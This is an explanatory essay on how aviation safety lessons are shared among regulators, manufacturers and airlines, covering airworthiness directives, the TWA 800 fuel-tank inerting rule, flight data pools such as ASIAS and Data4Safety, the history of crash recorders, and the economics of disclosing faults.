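Rival manufacturers can read the FAA's airworthiness directives. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* explains that the agency publishes them in full and that anyone can ask to get new ones by email for a particular make and type. An Airbus engineer could read every directive on the Boeing 737 and learn which part had failed, why the failure was dangerous, which aircraft were affected, and what airlines had to do by when. Some directives also incorporate the manufacturer's service document, which may describe the repair in detail.

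The manufacturer normally keeps its drawings, stress calculations and test results private. It may have given some of them to the FAA, but American law restricts what officials can disclose about trade secrets. The Airbus engineer might learn that a fitting cracked and that airlines must install a thicker one, but not what load cracked it. Without knowing the load, the engineer would find it hard to tell whether a similar fitting on an Airbus is safe.

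The directive would not require Airbus to check either, because it covers only the type design in which the FAA found the problem. If Airbus did check and found a dangerous defect, it would have to report that defect itself.

Airlines' service difficulty reports are another source, and the FAA lets the public search them. They are short and describe what failed in more detail than why. In the 1990s, the FAA was unsure whether the data that companies kept private differed much from what was public. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, began studying the question in the autumn of 1996. It observed that companies had often already collected the data but had difficulty selecting and using it.

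EU law limits what manufacturers can learn about competitors' equipment from the central database, which holds reports from the whole EU. Regulators and safety investigators can search it online, but manufacturers must request information and state a purpose. They can receive information about their own equipment, while data about other companies' equipment normally comes only in anonymous or combined form. A manufacturer can ask for more if it gives a detailed written justification, and the official who handles the request decides how much to release. The manufacturer can use the information only for the stated purpose and cannot pass it on without consent.

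A manufacturer could therefore find out how often a certain kind of pump fails, but the answer probably wouldn't name a rival's pump. The restriction makes companies less afraid that a report will help a competitor's sales team, but it also makes it harder for an engineer to recognise that two companies have the same problem.

### How lessons cross between manufacturers

Suppliers are probably the quickest route, because rival manufacturers often buy from the same ones. Under Part 21, a supplier that discovers it has delivered parts that may differ from the approved design must tell the manufacturer that bought them. If two rivals bought from the same bad batch, both should be told. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Spirit AeroSystems, which made structures for both Boeing and Airbus, had found titanium with falsified records in its supply chain, a problem that affected aircraft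 from both companies. A regulator can also issue a directive that covers an engine or a piece of equipment in any aircraft that carries it.

Accident investigators can help when two companies have independently made the same mistake and no shared part links their aircraft, because they are free to ask whether a problem extends beyond the aircraft they are investigating. In July 2013, a parked Boeing 787 caught fire at London's Heathrow airport. British investigators suspected an emergency transmitter made by Honeywell, which contained a lithium battery. Within a week, they recommended that the FAA review similar transmitters in other types of aircraft.

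The FAA can also issue a Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin to warn of a problem that does not meet the legal test for a directive. It can do this while the evidence is still limited, but nobody has to act on the bulletin.

Companies and officials also meet in joint safety teams. The best known in the United States is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, whose members include the FAA, airlines, unions and both Boeing and Airbus. Members study groups of accidents, agree on remedies and adopt them voluntarily. The team credits this work with much of the later fall in fatal accidents. Because all members must agree, this approach works best for measures that none of them strongly opposes.

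A new certification rule binds every manufacturer, whether or not it agrees. But the rule normally applies only to designs submitted for approval after it takes effect, and airlines can keep buying and flying aircraft of older designs for decades. To require changes to those older designs, the FAA has to write another rule and justify the cost of altering aircraft it has already approved as safe.

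### TWA 800 and the fuel tanks

TWA flight 800 shows how long this can take. The Boeing 747 exploded 12 minutes after leaving New York for Paris on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded in August 2000 that fuel vapour in the nearly empty centre wing tank had ignited. It was not certain what had lit the vapour, but thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage down the fuel gauge wiring.

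The air-conditioning units directly beneath the tank had heated the little fuel left in it and helped to fill the space above with flammable vapour. Boeing and the FAA had accepted that the vapour might sometimes be flammable and relied on keeping every spark out of the tank. Other manufacturers designed their aircraft on the same assumption, which the NTSB named as a contributing factor in the crash. An order to repair one wiring fault in one model could not correct an error in how the whole industry designed fuel tanks.

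In December 1996, five months after the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to require designs that prevented flammable vapour from forming. One option was inerting, which uses nitrogen to displace enough of the oxygen in a tank that the vapour cannot burn. The NTSB also suggested quicker measures, such as loading cooler fuel into the centre tank before take-off.

The FAA dealt with ignition sources first, issuing Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 88 in May 2001. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Parts* lists it as "Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluation Requirements". The regulation gave manufacturers of large jet and turboprop aircraft 18 months to re-examine the fuel tanks of designs the FAA had already approved, look for anything that could ignite the fuel vapour, and work out how to prevent it. Companies that had modified the fuel systems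 of other manufacturers' aircraft had to do the same.

A directive could not have done this, because nobody had yet found a specific unsafe condition in most of these aircraft. The reviews revealed ignition sources that the original designers had missed, and led to dozens of directives. The FAA came to doubt that engineers could ever find all such sources, which strengthened the case for inerting.

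The main objection to inerting was cost. In 2001, an advisory committee with many industry members concluded that none of the inerting systems it had studied was worth the money. FAA engineers then developed a simpler one. It used compressed air from the engines, so it did not need a heavy compressor, and passed the air through membranes that separated out much of the oxygen. They tested it in flight on an Airbus A320 in 2003.

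The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005 and estimated that it would cost $808 million over 49 years, including $313 million to alter existing aircraft. U.S. airlines objected to the expense when several of the largest were in bankruptcy. Airbus argued that the wiring in its own aircraft made inerting unnecessary.

The accident record gave Airbus some support. Centre tanks had also exploded on parked Boeing 737s at Manila in 1990 and Bangkok in 2001, and no Airbus had had a similar explosion. But these explosions were so rare that a fleet could easily avoid one for years by luck. Airbus also put air-conditioning units beneath the centre tanks of several of its models. The FAA was probably right to judge the tanks by how often their vapour was flammable, instead of waiting for one to explode.

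It was harder to tell how many explosions the 2001 reviews had already prevented. If the reviews had removed nearly every source of ignition, airlines would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a danger that had mostly gone. The FAA assumed that the reviews would prevent about half of future explosions, but there had been too few explosions to provide much evidence for an exact figure.

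The FAA issued the final rule in July 2008, at an estimated cost of about $1 billion. It required inerting or an equivalent protection on Boeing and Airbus models with heated centre tanks. It did not apply to cargo aircraft already in service, where an explosion would kill far fewer people. EASA accepted the case for protecting new aircraft but did not order airlines to alter their existing ones.

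| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommends preventing flammable vapour | December 1996 | 5 months |
| FAA orders the design reviews | May 2001 | 4 years 10 months |
| FAA proposes the flammability rule | November 2005 | 9 years 4 months |
| FAA issues the final rule | July 2008 | 12 years |
| New aircraft must comply | December 2010 | 14 years 5 months |
| Deadline for passenger aircraft already in service | December 2017 | 21 years 5 months |

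The FAA took 12 years to issue a final rule, then gave airlines more than nine years to modify their existing fleets. Airlines could have another year if they agreed to cool parked aircraft with air supplied from the ground, which kept the fuel tanks from heating up as much. Part of the delay was reasonable, because in 1996 nobody had an inerting system that was light and cheap enough for airliners. But the FAA could have pressed for one earlier, and the cooling measures did not need new technology.

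Boeing had known about the heat for longer than these dates suggest. The study it failed to give the NTSB dated from 1980 and covered the heating of the centre tank in the military 747. Boeing had done it for the US Air Force, and the civil side of the industry did not learn from it. A study of a hazard is not obviously a "failure, malfunction, or defect", so section 21.3 probably would not have required Boeing to send it to the FAA, and Airbus would have had no right to see it in any case.

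## How do competing airlines pool data from ordinary flights?

Rival airlines share more information with one another than rival manufacturers do. They pool data from millions of flights, almost all of them uneventful, to look for hazards that no single airline would notice. Each airline first searches its own recordings.

### How an airline monitors its own flights

Flight data monitoring is an airline's routine analysis of data from ordinary flights. The American version is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The data usually come from the quick access recorder. Some of these recorders store more than 2,000 parameters and take readings much more often than the crash-protected recorder. Maintenance crews used to replace the tape or disk every few days and send the used one to the airline's main base. Newer systems use memory cards or send the files wirelessly.

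Software then searches each flight for conditions that the airline has defined in advance, which the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) calls events. A descent of more than 1,000 feet per minute on approach might be one. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority suggests many others in *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, such as banking too steeply below 100 feet, and lets each airline set its own limits.

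One event the software can detect is an approach flown too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that an aircraft 1,000 feet above the airport should be flying no more than 20 knots faster than its reference landing speed. In clear weather, the pilots have until 500 feet to slow to that limit. The reference speed depends on the aircraft's weight and flap setting, so the software must calculate it for each flight. If the reference speed is 140 knots, any speed above 160 knots below the set height would count as an event. The airline might grade 165 knots as minor and 175 as severe. Flight recorders do not store visibility, so the airline must either add weather reports or choose one height for every flight.

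Excess speed is worth looking for. A Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997. It found that "high-energy" approaches, in which the aircraft comes in too fast or too high, helped cause 30% of them.

An analyst still has to check that the event was real. A damaged sensor may have produced a false reading, or the pilots may have had a good reason for what they did. In one FAA example, an aircraft strays from the radio beam leading to one runway because its pilots are switching to the runway beside it.

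A team from the airline and the pilots' union reviews the events without seeing who was flying. If the team needs to know more, it goes through a "gatekeeper", usually a working airline captain chosen by the union. The gatekeeper can look up who the crew were for a limited period, and nobody may contact a pilot about an event unless the gatekeeper agrees. The pilot might explain, for example, that a controller had asked for extra speed to keep traffic moving, which the recorder would not show.

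In these conversations, a pilot may have to explain an approach flown more than a month earlier. For offshore helicopters, *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, allows operators up to 22 days to process most flights and another 15 to validate most of the serious events.

An airline can rarely tell from a single fast approach what caused it. The FAA found that combined data from many flights were more useful than detailed data from one. If every type of aircraft in an airline's fleet descends too steeply into a particular airport, the arrival procedure there may be at fault. If only one type does, the airline can look at that aircraft or at how it trains the pilots who fly it.

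Airlines increasingly keep some measurements from flights that triggered no event. For instance, if an airline's aircraft touch down slightly farther along the runway each month, the airline can notice the trend before one lands dangerously far along.

The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025) describes how monitoring changed one airline's training. During a routine check of go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away, the airline found that one crew had waited more than 30 seconds after moving the flaps before raising the landing gear. The airline added go-arounds to its next round of simulator checks. In those checks, pilots easily forgot the gear if the pilot not flying missed the "positive climb" call, which confirms that the aircraft is going up. The regulator advises airlines to keep watching the data after such a change, in case it has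 moved the risk elsewhere.

### Where monitoring is compulsory

ICAO requires airlines to have a monitoring programme for aircraft over 27,000 kilograms, which covers all but the smaller regional airliners. The requirement also covers aircraft over 15,000 kilograms with more than 19 passenger seats, if they receive their first certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2027. The European Union requires monitoring for commercial aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms.

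An airline can meet such a requirement with a poor programme. After a serious incident involving an Airbus A340 at Bogotá in March 2017, the BEA asked EASA to ensure that European airlines' programmes monitored take-off performance, including at least unusually long take-offs. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) says that the agency's earlier guidance set no minimum performance for the main steps of a programme and no minimum list of risks to cover. The new guidance sets both, but it does not apply until two years after publication.

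In the United States, monitoring flight data is voluntary. If an airline wants the FAA to promise not to use the data to punish it, it must get its programme approved and then give the FAA combined results that can't be traced to individual pilots. In 2008, only 20 American airlines routinely analysed their flight data. The FAA still listed its 2004 guidance as active in May 2026.

### Why one airline's data are not enough

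Suppose crews make a certain mistake once in every 100,000 flights, and it sometimes leads to a crash. On average, an airline with 50,000 flights a year would see the mistake once every two years, while a pool of 10 million flights a year would contain 100 cases.

| | 50,000 flights a year | 1 million flights a year | 10 million flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases a year | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
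| Chance of a year with no cases | 61% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |
| Average number if the mistake becomes twice as common | 1 | 20 | 200 |

The small airline would probably see no cases in any given year, and when one did appear, it would look like an isolated error by one crew. If the mistake became twice as common, the airline would see one case a year instead of one every two years, and could easily put the difference down to chance. The pool's total, normally 100, would vary by about 10 in either direction (the square root of 100), so a jump to 200 would be unmistakable.

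A large airline needs the pool less but still benefits from it. With ten cases a year, it can tell that a problem exists, but probably not whether the problem occurs mostly at certain airports, in certain weather or on one type of aircraft. Analysts need to know that before they can suggest a remedy.

In August 2006, a Comair regional jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew took off from the wrong runway. According to Rosenkrans, in *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008), the FAA then searched 5.4 million safety records and found 116 earlier events of the same kind. It also identified nine airport layouts that made the mistake more likely. Jay Pardee, who ran the FAA's safety analysis office, thought that any single airline's data would have contained at most one of those events.

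Lexington also shows that collecting records in one place isn't enough. Most of the 5.4 million records were already in national databases run by NASA, the NTSB and the FAA. The FAA found the pattern in ten days, but only after the crash, "knowing what we were looking for", as Pardee put it. It also needed software that could search written reports, and such software had only recently become good enough.

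A pool also makes it easier to tell whether safety is improving. The Flight Safety Foundation runs one for corporate jets, whose operators often have only a few aircraft each. Unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is not on the right path at the right speed in time to land, fell from 12.8% of approaches in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. The margin of error shrank as more operators joined. But the new members may have been flying better approaches all along, so individual operators may not have improved by that much.

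### The American pool

The FAA and the aviation industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in October 2007. Crashes had become so rare that studying them was no longer enough to find the next danger.

Four airlines agreed to share their data at the start, according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, but ASIAS's *About* pages give the number as seven. Both may be right for slightly different dates, since Rosenkrans also counted seven in April 2008. By the programme's fifteenth anniversary, 46 airlines were contributing, accounting for over 99% of US airline operations. ASIAS now has agreements with more than 220 operators, including business jet and helicopter operators.

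The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, is the trusted intermediary. It doesn't compete with the airlines and cannot fine anyone. But it had worked for the FAA for decades before the FAA chose it for this job, so airlines had some reason to be cautious. MITRE had to show them that it could protect their data and keep the sources anonymous. It also signed an agreement with each airline specifying how the airline would remove identifying details and how ASIAS could use the remaining data.

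Besides flight data, the pool contains reports from airlines in which their pilots describe mistakes and problems. Air traffic controllers have a similar scheme. The FAA supplies radar tracks and airlines' service difficulty reports. Analysts can also look up the weather at the time of a flight.

Each of these sources helps explain the others. Flight data might show that an aircraft suddenly turned while landing on autopilot. The pilots might report that the autopilot had followed a faulty radio beam, and radar could show whether another aircraft had been in a position to disturb the beam. ASIAS says that its 2021 study of abnormal signals from instrument landing systems, which guide aircraft to the runway by radio, was possible only because analysts could combine sources in this way.

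At first the airlines kept the original data on their own premises and sent MITRE only encrypted summaries without names. In 2015 the participants agreed to let analysts match different kinds of data flight by flight, which shows more about each flight but requires more trust.

Removing an airline's name from the data does not always hide its identity. If only one member flies a certain type of aircraft to a small airport, anyone who sees a figure for that type at that airport can guess whose flights it describes. The people who run the pool therefore have to limit how finely they break down the results they share, even though a finer breakdown would often be more useful to engineers.

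Members own the data they submit, and no other member can open the files directly. Under the rules in ASIAS's *About* pages, access works roughly like this:

| Participant | What it can see | What it cannot open |
|---|---|---|
| Member airline | Its own data, the combined industry figures to compare them with, and the results of studies | Another airline's submissions |
| Manufacturer | Its own data, combined figures and the results of studies | Airlines' submissions, even for aircraft it built |
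| FAA | Its own radar and other records, combined figures and the results of studies | Airlines' submissions |

An airline that finds its rate of unstable approaches is twice the industry's can look for the reason, but it can't find out which competitor does best and copy it. The FAA may learn more about a particular airline outside the pool. Rosenkrans describes quarterly meetings where airlines told local FAA staff about trends in their flight data and how they were responding, without handing over the data. The NTSB was not originally among the recipients, but Avionews' *US Aviation industry, FAA share safety information with NTSB* reports that the FAA, airlines and unions later agreed to give it summarised information.

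Airline safety staff also describe problems they have come across at regular meetings called InfoShare. ASIAS analysts then search the pooled data to see whether other airlines have had the same problems. The meetings partly make up for the anonymity of the data, because an airline can choose to explain in person what happened to it.

For most of its history, ASIAS answered to an executive board of government and industry members. The board decided what the analysts would study, so the FAA alone could not tell MITRE to search the airlines' data for violations. In 2024 ASIAS became part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team, a larger partnership between government and industry, which is now responsible for protecting members' trust. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, an FAA order that followed an August 2025 proposal exempts from public disclosure most information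 that members volunteer through the team.

### Two hazards it found

The first ASIAS study, which began in December 2007, looked at the automatic warnings pilots get when an airliner is getting too close to high ground. Flight data showed clusters of these warnings near several mountain airports. The FAA worried that pilots who heard too many needless warnings would be slower to react to a real one.

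Analysts marked the position of each warning on a terrain map, and added radar tracks and the lowest altitudes controllers could assign in each area. At one airport, at least six arrivals in one day had dropped below one of those altitudes. Controllers had given some flights sharp turns or steep descents, which made it hard for the pilots to level off in time. The version of the warning software also seemed to matter, because newer versions took better account of rising ground and fast descents.

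An airline could have seen the warnings in its own data, but it could not easily have learned that rivals' pilots were getting them in the same places, and it did not have the controllers' radar records. The analysts suggested changes to the controllers' minimum altitudes, the arrival routes and the warning software. From 2009 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team adopted three voluntary remedies based on the study.

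The other hazard was at Denver, where aircraft land side by side on parallel runways 16L and 16R. Collision-avoidance systems on aircraft approaching one runway kept ordering pilots to climb or descend in response to aircraft approaching the other. In 2022, after an analysis by ASIAS, Denver adopted an approach to 16R angled at three degrees, which keeps the two streams of aircraft farther apart until they are near the airport. ASIAS describes this as the end of a "decade-long effort".

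A known problem at one airport can take ten years to fix. ASIAS can show that a hazard exists, but it cannot redesign an approach or order an airline to change its training. The safety teams rely on voluntary action, and the FAA often responds with a non-binding alert. In 2014, for example, it used ASIAS data to warn airlines about crews who tried to take off without extending the flaps. ASIAS had been running for 17 years by January 2025, but it did not prevent the collision of two aircraft near Washington that month.

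### Europe and the rest of the world

EASA's equivalent, Data4Safety, is newer. It tested the idea from 2017 to 2022, then began building the full programme with 12 founding members. By October 2024 it had 59, according to EASA (2024):

- EASA itself and 24 national aviation authorities
- 14 airlines, including Ryanair, easyJet, British Airways and KLM
- Airbus and Boeing
- eight air traffic control organisations
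- eight airports or airport companies
- one association each for pilots and air traffic controllers

Some large airlines, including Lufthansa and Air France, were not on the list, although Air France's regional subsidiary HOP! was. EASA planned to move the programme from development to full operation in 2026.

Data4Safety works much like ASIAS. An outside organisation holds and processes the data under the supervision of a panel of members. Airlines can compare themselves with others without learning who the others are, which EASA calls "blind benchmarking". Data4Safety's first two studies in the development phase covered altimeters set to the wrong pressure, which can leave an aircraft lower than its pilots believe, and aircraft that accelerate or climb too slowly at take-off.

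Data4Safety differs from ASIAS mainly in who takes part. National regulators make up about two-fifths of its members, because each country in Europe has its own. This could help a finding reach the officials who must act on it, but it also means that an airline has to trust many more regulators, including those of countries it only flies to, than an American airline does when it joins ASIAS.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a worldwide pool called Flight Data eXchange. In December 2023 it held data from 15 million flights by 7,500 aircraft, according to IATA (2023). IATA also said that 198 airlines contributed to its data programmes, but some of them share only other kinds of data, such as incident reports. IATA calls itself a "trusted custodian". It cannot punish airlines, but it represents their commercial interests, so it is less neutral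 than MITRE.

Airlines that contribute flight data can use the exchange for free. They can compare their results with the combined figures for similar aircraft and look at a particular region, airport or phase of flight. Before flying to an unfamiliar airport, an airline could check whether others tend to have unstable approaches there.

These comparisons work only if all airlines count events the same way. If one airline flags approaches that are 15 knots too fast and another waits until 20, the stricter one will report more events even if both airlines' pilots fly identically. IATA therefore collects the raw data and applies one set of definitions to all of it. IATA's *Flight Data eXchange (FDX)* says that the limits are broad to suit many airlines, and that the exchange does not replace an airline's own monitoring.

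IATA also processes only a sample of the flight data it receives, enough to represent each region. A sample is enough to measure how often airlines make unstable approaches, which are common, but it is much less useful for rare events. If a pool received data from 10 million flights a year and processed only one flight in ten, it would find about 10 cases of a one-in-100,000 mistake instead of 100. A single large airline could find as many by checking all its own flights.

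## Why would firms not do all this on their own?

Airlines chose to join the data pools, but crash recorders reached most airliners only because governments required them. US regulators introduced recorder rules in 1941 and 1947 but withdrew both, and adopted a lasting rule only in 1957.

### Three attempts at a rule

At the time, the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules for American airlines and investigated their accidents. Its first recorder rule took effect on 1 April 1941 and covered only certain airlines, according to aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*, a repost of the FAA's chronology. The Board withdrew the rule in June 1944 because wartime shortages kept airlines from maintaining the recorders. Grossi adds that no recorder that could survive a crash was available and that the Board had already postponed the deadline three times.

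In September 1947 the Board tried again to require recorders, expecting them to promote safety and help establish the facts of accidents. It believed that they "are now available" (Civil Aeronautics Board, *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations*, 1947). But on 30 June 1948, the day before airlines had to comply, it cancelled the rule because there were too few recorders and nobody knew how dependable they were. The airlines' trade association agreed to test some in service and report the results (Civil Aeronautics Board, *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operation*, 1948). The Board meant to set a new deadline after the trials, but nine years passed before it adopted another rule.

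By then people were arguing about cost as well as reliability, and the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) gives both sides. Supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about a quarter of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents thought the share was very small, and put the cost to the scheduled airlines at about $9 million over five years. They also doubted the reliability of the only recorder then available, and cited the two withdrawn rules as a reason to wait for better evidence.

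As a compromise, the Board required recorders from July 1958 only on aircraft over 12,500 pounds that were certified to fly above 25,000 feet, mainly the new jets. Airlines had little experience of flying that high, so there was more to learn, and a recorder added relatively little to the price of these expensive aircraft. The Board accepted that recorders would cost too much on older and smaller types. In 1960 the FAA, which had taken over the rules, dropped the altitude limit.

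The opponents had reason to criticize the quality of the early recorders. These scratched their readings onto metal foil that moved six inches an hour, so a whole accident could fit into a tenth of an inch, which investigators had to read through a microscope. Many sat in the cockpit area or the wheel well, where fire or impact destroyed them. But few companies had a reason to build better ones until airlines had to buy them. Grossi notes that the 1957 rule created a market that attracted more manufacturers. In the 1960s the FAA moved recorders to the tail and raised the shock they had to survive from 100 to 1,000 times the force of gravity.

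### David Warren's voice recorder

Meanwhile, David Warren, an Australian chemist, was trying to interest people in recording pilots' voices. In 1953 he attended a meeting in Melbourne about the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. He had recently seen a pocket dictation machine that recorded on steel wire, and he realized that such a device could preserve a crew's last words. In April 1954 he proposed a recorder with a two-minute loop. The government laboratory where he worked sent his paper to manufacturers, airlines and authorities in several countries, but none of them took up the idea.

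*The ARL 'Black Box' Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001), based on the laboratory's archives and interviews with surviving participants, describes a deadlock between manufacturers and the government. Manufacturers did not want to build the recorder unless the government required it, and the Department of Civil Aviation would not require it until somebody had built one that worked. Australian newspapers later blamed short-sighted bureaucrats instead.

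The officials had several reasons for holding back. In July 1958 the department wrote that the device had "little immediate use in civil aircraft", which critics have quoted ever since. In the same letter, it offered to arrange trials but refused to pay for development. Peter Langford, who wrote the letter, later explained that the department's job was safety and that a recorder would not make a crash less likely. The department had also once required a piece of equipment that then failed, at great expense to the airlines. The air force's scientific adviser was blunter, calling the loss of aircraft "an accepted risk with a predictable cost".

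Langford was right about the aircraft that carries the recorder, but other aircraft may avoid the same accident because of what investigators learn from the recording. Most of that benefit goes to people who did not pay for the recorder.

Companies mostly objected that the flight recorder wouldn't make money. EMI, a British electronics company, took over the project at the end of 1958 and handed it back about six months later, when its financial staff concluded that the costs would at least equal the profits. John Bibo, a manager at the airline Ansett, recalled that airlines were preoccupied with metal fatigue and saw the recorder as "a solution looking for a problem". Australia had had few crashes, and Warren didn't blame the department for seeing little urgency. The Australian government eventually received £1,000 for the design and made no other profit from it, according to the National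 Museum of Australia's *Black box flight recorders*.

Pilots objected to being overheard. Warren had expected this, and pointed out that a two-minute loop would erase everything said in flight before the aircraft reached the gate. In 1960 the Australian pilots' union warned that it would object to "a spy flying alongside the pilot". The union accepted the use of recordings to investigate crashes that had killed the crew, but not their use against pilots in court.

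The pilots were asking for conditions, and by March 1961 their union supported recorders in principle. But pilots could still switch the recorders off if they thought the conditions had been broken. When police seized the voice recorder from a hijacked airliner in 1983, the union authorised its president to tell all Australian pilots to do so. He never had to give that instruction, because the police could not decode the tape.

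### From Mackay to the Boeing 737

On 10 June 1960 a Fokker Friendship airliner crashed into the sea off Mackay, in Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The board of inquiry could not determine the cause. Campbell, in *Developments in Flight Recorder Equipment and Analysis*, quotes the board's remark that a record of the pilots' conversation and the instrument readings would have been "enlightening". In 1961 the government ordered airlines to fit recorders by January 1963, which made Australia the first country to require voice recorders.

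The officials' worries about reliability had some basis. The government had to postpone the deadline to January 1965, and a Viscount airliner that crashed in Queensland in September 1966 still had no recorder because of continuing problems with the equipment. Australian airlines also did not buy Warren's design. The two largest ordered American recorders together, partly because it was convenient to have one type throughout the country.

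In the United States, the FAA studied voice recording in 1960 and found it feasible despite cockpit noise. It required voice recorders on turbine-powered airliners from July 1966, and on pressurised airliners with four piston engines from January 1967.

The rules on flight data then fell behind the aircraft. A 1972 rule required more measurements, but only on designs approved after September 1969. Boeing had won approval for the 737 before then, so airlines could equip new 737s to the 1957 standard. The NTSB kept asking for better recorders, and the FAA repeatedly cited cost. The FAA tightened the rules in 1987 and 1988, after several prominent accidents.

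Two more crashes, of a United Airlines 737 at Colorado Springs in 1991 and a USAir 737 near Pittsburgh in 1994, killed everyone on board. Investigators came to suspect the rudder, but neither flight data recorder had stored the rudder's position or how the pilots were using the pedals. The NTSB urged the FAA to have every 737 record this information by the end of 1995, but the FAA rejected that deadline. Its August 1997 rule required airliners to record the pilots' control inputs and the movements that resulted, but gave airlines until August 2001 to modify aircraft already in service. The same rule set the list of 88 measurements for new airliners.

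### Why silence can pay

Cost and poor technology explain much of this history, but not why a firm that knows about a fault wouldn't tell its competitors, when that takes only a letter. A simple game with invented numbers shows one reason.

Suppose two manufacturers have each found a fault that the other's aircraft may share. Disclosing it costs a firm 3, through lost sales, lawsuits and awkward questions from customers. The rival gains 5, because it can correct its own aircraft before one crashes. If both disclose, each gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2.

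| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | Both get 0 |

A does better by staying silent whatever B does. If B discloses, A gets 5 by staying silent and 2 by disclosing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 3 by disclosing. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and get nothing, although each would get 2 if both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

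The size of the rival's gain does not change the result. If disclosure were worth 500 to B instead of 5, A would still save 3 by saying nothing. A company whose managers cared about strangers' lives might disclose anyway, but the game does not include that motive.

A law can change these payoffs by fining firms that hide faults. If the regulator catches every firm that does so, any fine above 3 is enough to deter them. If it catches only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 30. Both firms might welcome such a law, since it would bind them both and leave each with 2 instead of nothing.

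Disclosure can also become worthwhile for a firm without a law. Suppose anonymity reduces the harm to the firm from disclosing from 3 to 1, and the firm gains 2 because sharing makes flying safer and increases public trust.

| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |

Now A is better off by 1 if it discloses, whatever B does. Both changes are necessary. With only anonymity or only a gain in trust, a firm that discloses is still 1 worse off than if it had kept quiet.

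A third way is to share the results only with firms that contribute. If A discloses at the original cost of 3 and B does not, B now gets nothing instead of 5. Once both have joined, neither can gain by leaving. But neither wants to join alone, so somebody has to persuade them to start together.

Firms that deal with each other for years may also share faults because they fear retaliation if they don't. Suppose each firm discloses its faults until the other hides one, and then never discloses again. A firm that hides a fault gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest one gets 2 every round. If there is always a 60% chance of another round, the honest firm can expect 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 in total, so the two strategies are equally good. Above 60%, honesty is the better strategy. But the threat of retaliation works only if firms can tell when a rival has hidden a fault, and they often can't.

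### Why pools could be voluntary and fault reports could not

The data pools use several of these remedies. The rate of unstable approaches at an airport is useful to an airline even if it does not know which airlines flew them, so the pool can leave out the names. In ASIAS, only members can compare themselves with the combined figures. An airline that sends in data from all its ordinary flights also does not have to decide whether to report each fault.

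A manufacturer's fault report is of little use unless it names the product. A mechanic has to know which part to inspect and on which model, and anyone who knows the model knows who built it. Firms therefore still have a strong reason not to disclose faults, and a legal duty is the most obvious way to get them to do it anyway.

Anonymity doesn't help with crash recorders, because everyone knows whose aircraft crashed. An airline pays for a recorder it will probably never need, and if one of its aircraft does crash, the recording may be used against it. Most of the benefit goes to other airlines and their passengers. With quick access recorders, the airline keeps much of the benefit through better training and maintenance, and many airlines fitted them voluntarily.

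The game does not explain the rest of the history well. The rules of the 1940s failed mainly because adequate recorders did not exist, and pilots opposed voice recorders for reasons unrelated to competition between firms. The gain of 2 from public trust is also only an assumption. Passengers might punish only the airline that crashed, and the others would then have less reason to help it.

### What happens to share prices after a crash

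Economists have tried to measure how much a crash costs an airline by looking at share prices. If investors expect the crash to reduce the airline's future profits, its shares should fall more than the overall market. This extra fall estimates the total loss investors expect, including higher insurance premiums and lost passengers.

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews this research. The main studies of airlines are *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) and one by Mitchell and Maloney (1989), which separates crashes caused by pilot error from those in which the airline was not at fault. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) looks at manufacturers.

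| Study | Crashes | Average fall in share price | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, 1962–85 | 1.5% over two days | About $12 million (1990 dollars) |
| Mitchell and Maloney | 34 accidents caused by pilot error, 1964–87 | 2.3% over two days | About $31 million (1990 dollars) |
| Chalk | 19 accidents in which the aircraft was suspect | About 4% over five days | About $21 million |

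These penalties are small. Borenstein and Zimmerman's average loss of $12 million per airline is roughly $29 million in 2024 dollars. The official American value of preventing one death is $13.7 million, so that loss is equivalent to about two deaths. Borenstein and Zimmerman describe the losses as quite small compared with the total cost of a crash to society.

Mitchell and Maloney found that higher insurance premiums accounted for part of the fall in an airline's value after a crash that was its fault. The extra liability premiums over five years added up to about 90% of one year's premium before the crash. Together with higher premiums for insuring its aircraft, this came to about $10 million, or between a third and a half of the fall. Shares in airlines that were not at fault fell about half as much, but the estimates were so imprecise that the two groups might not really differ, so it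 is hard to say whether investors were punishing carelessness or just bad luck.

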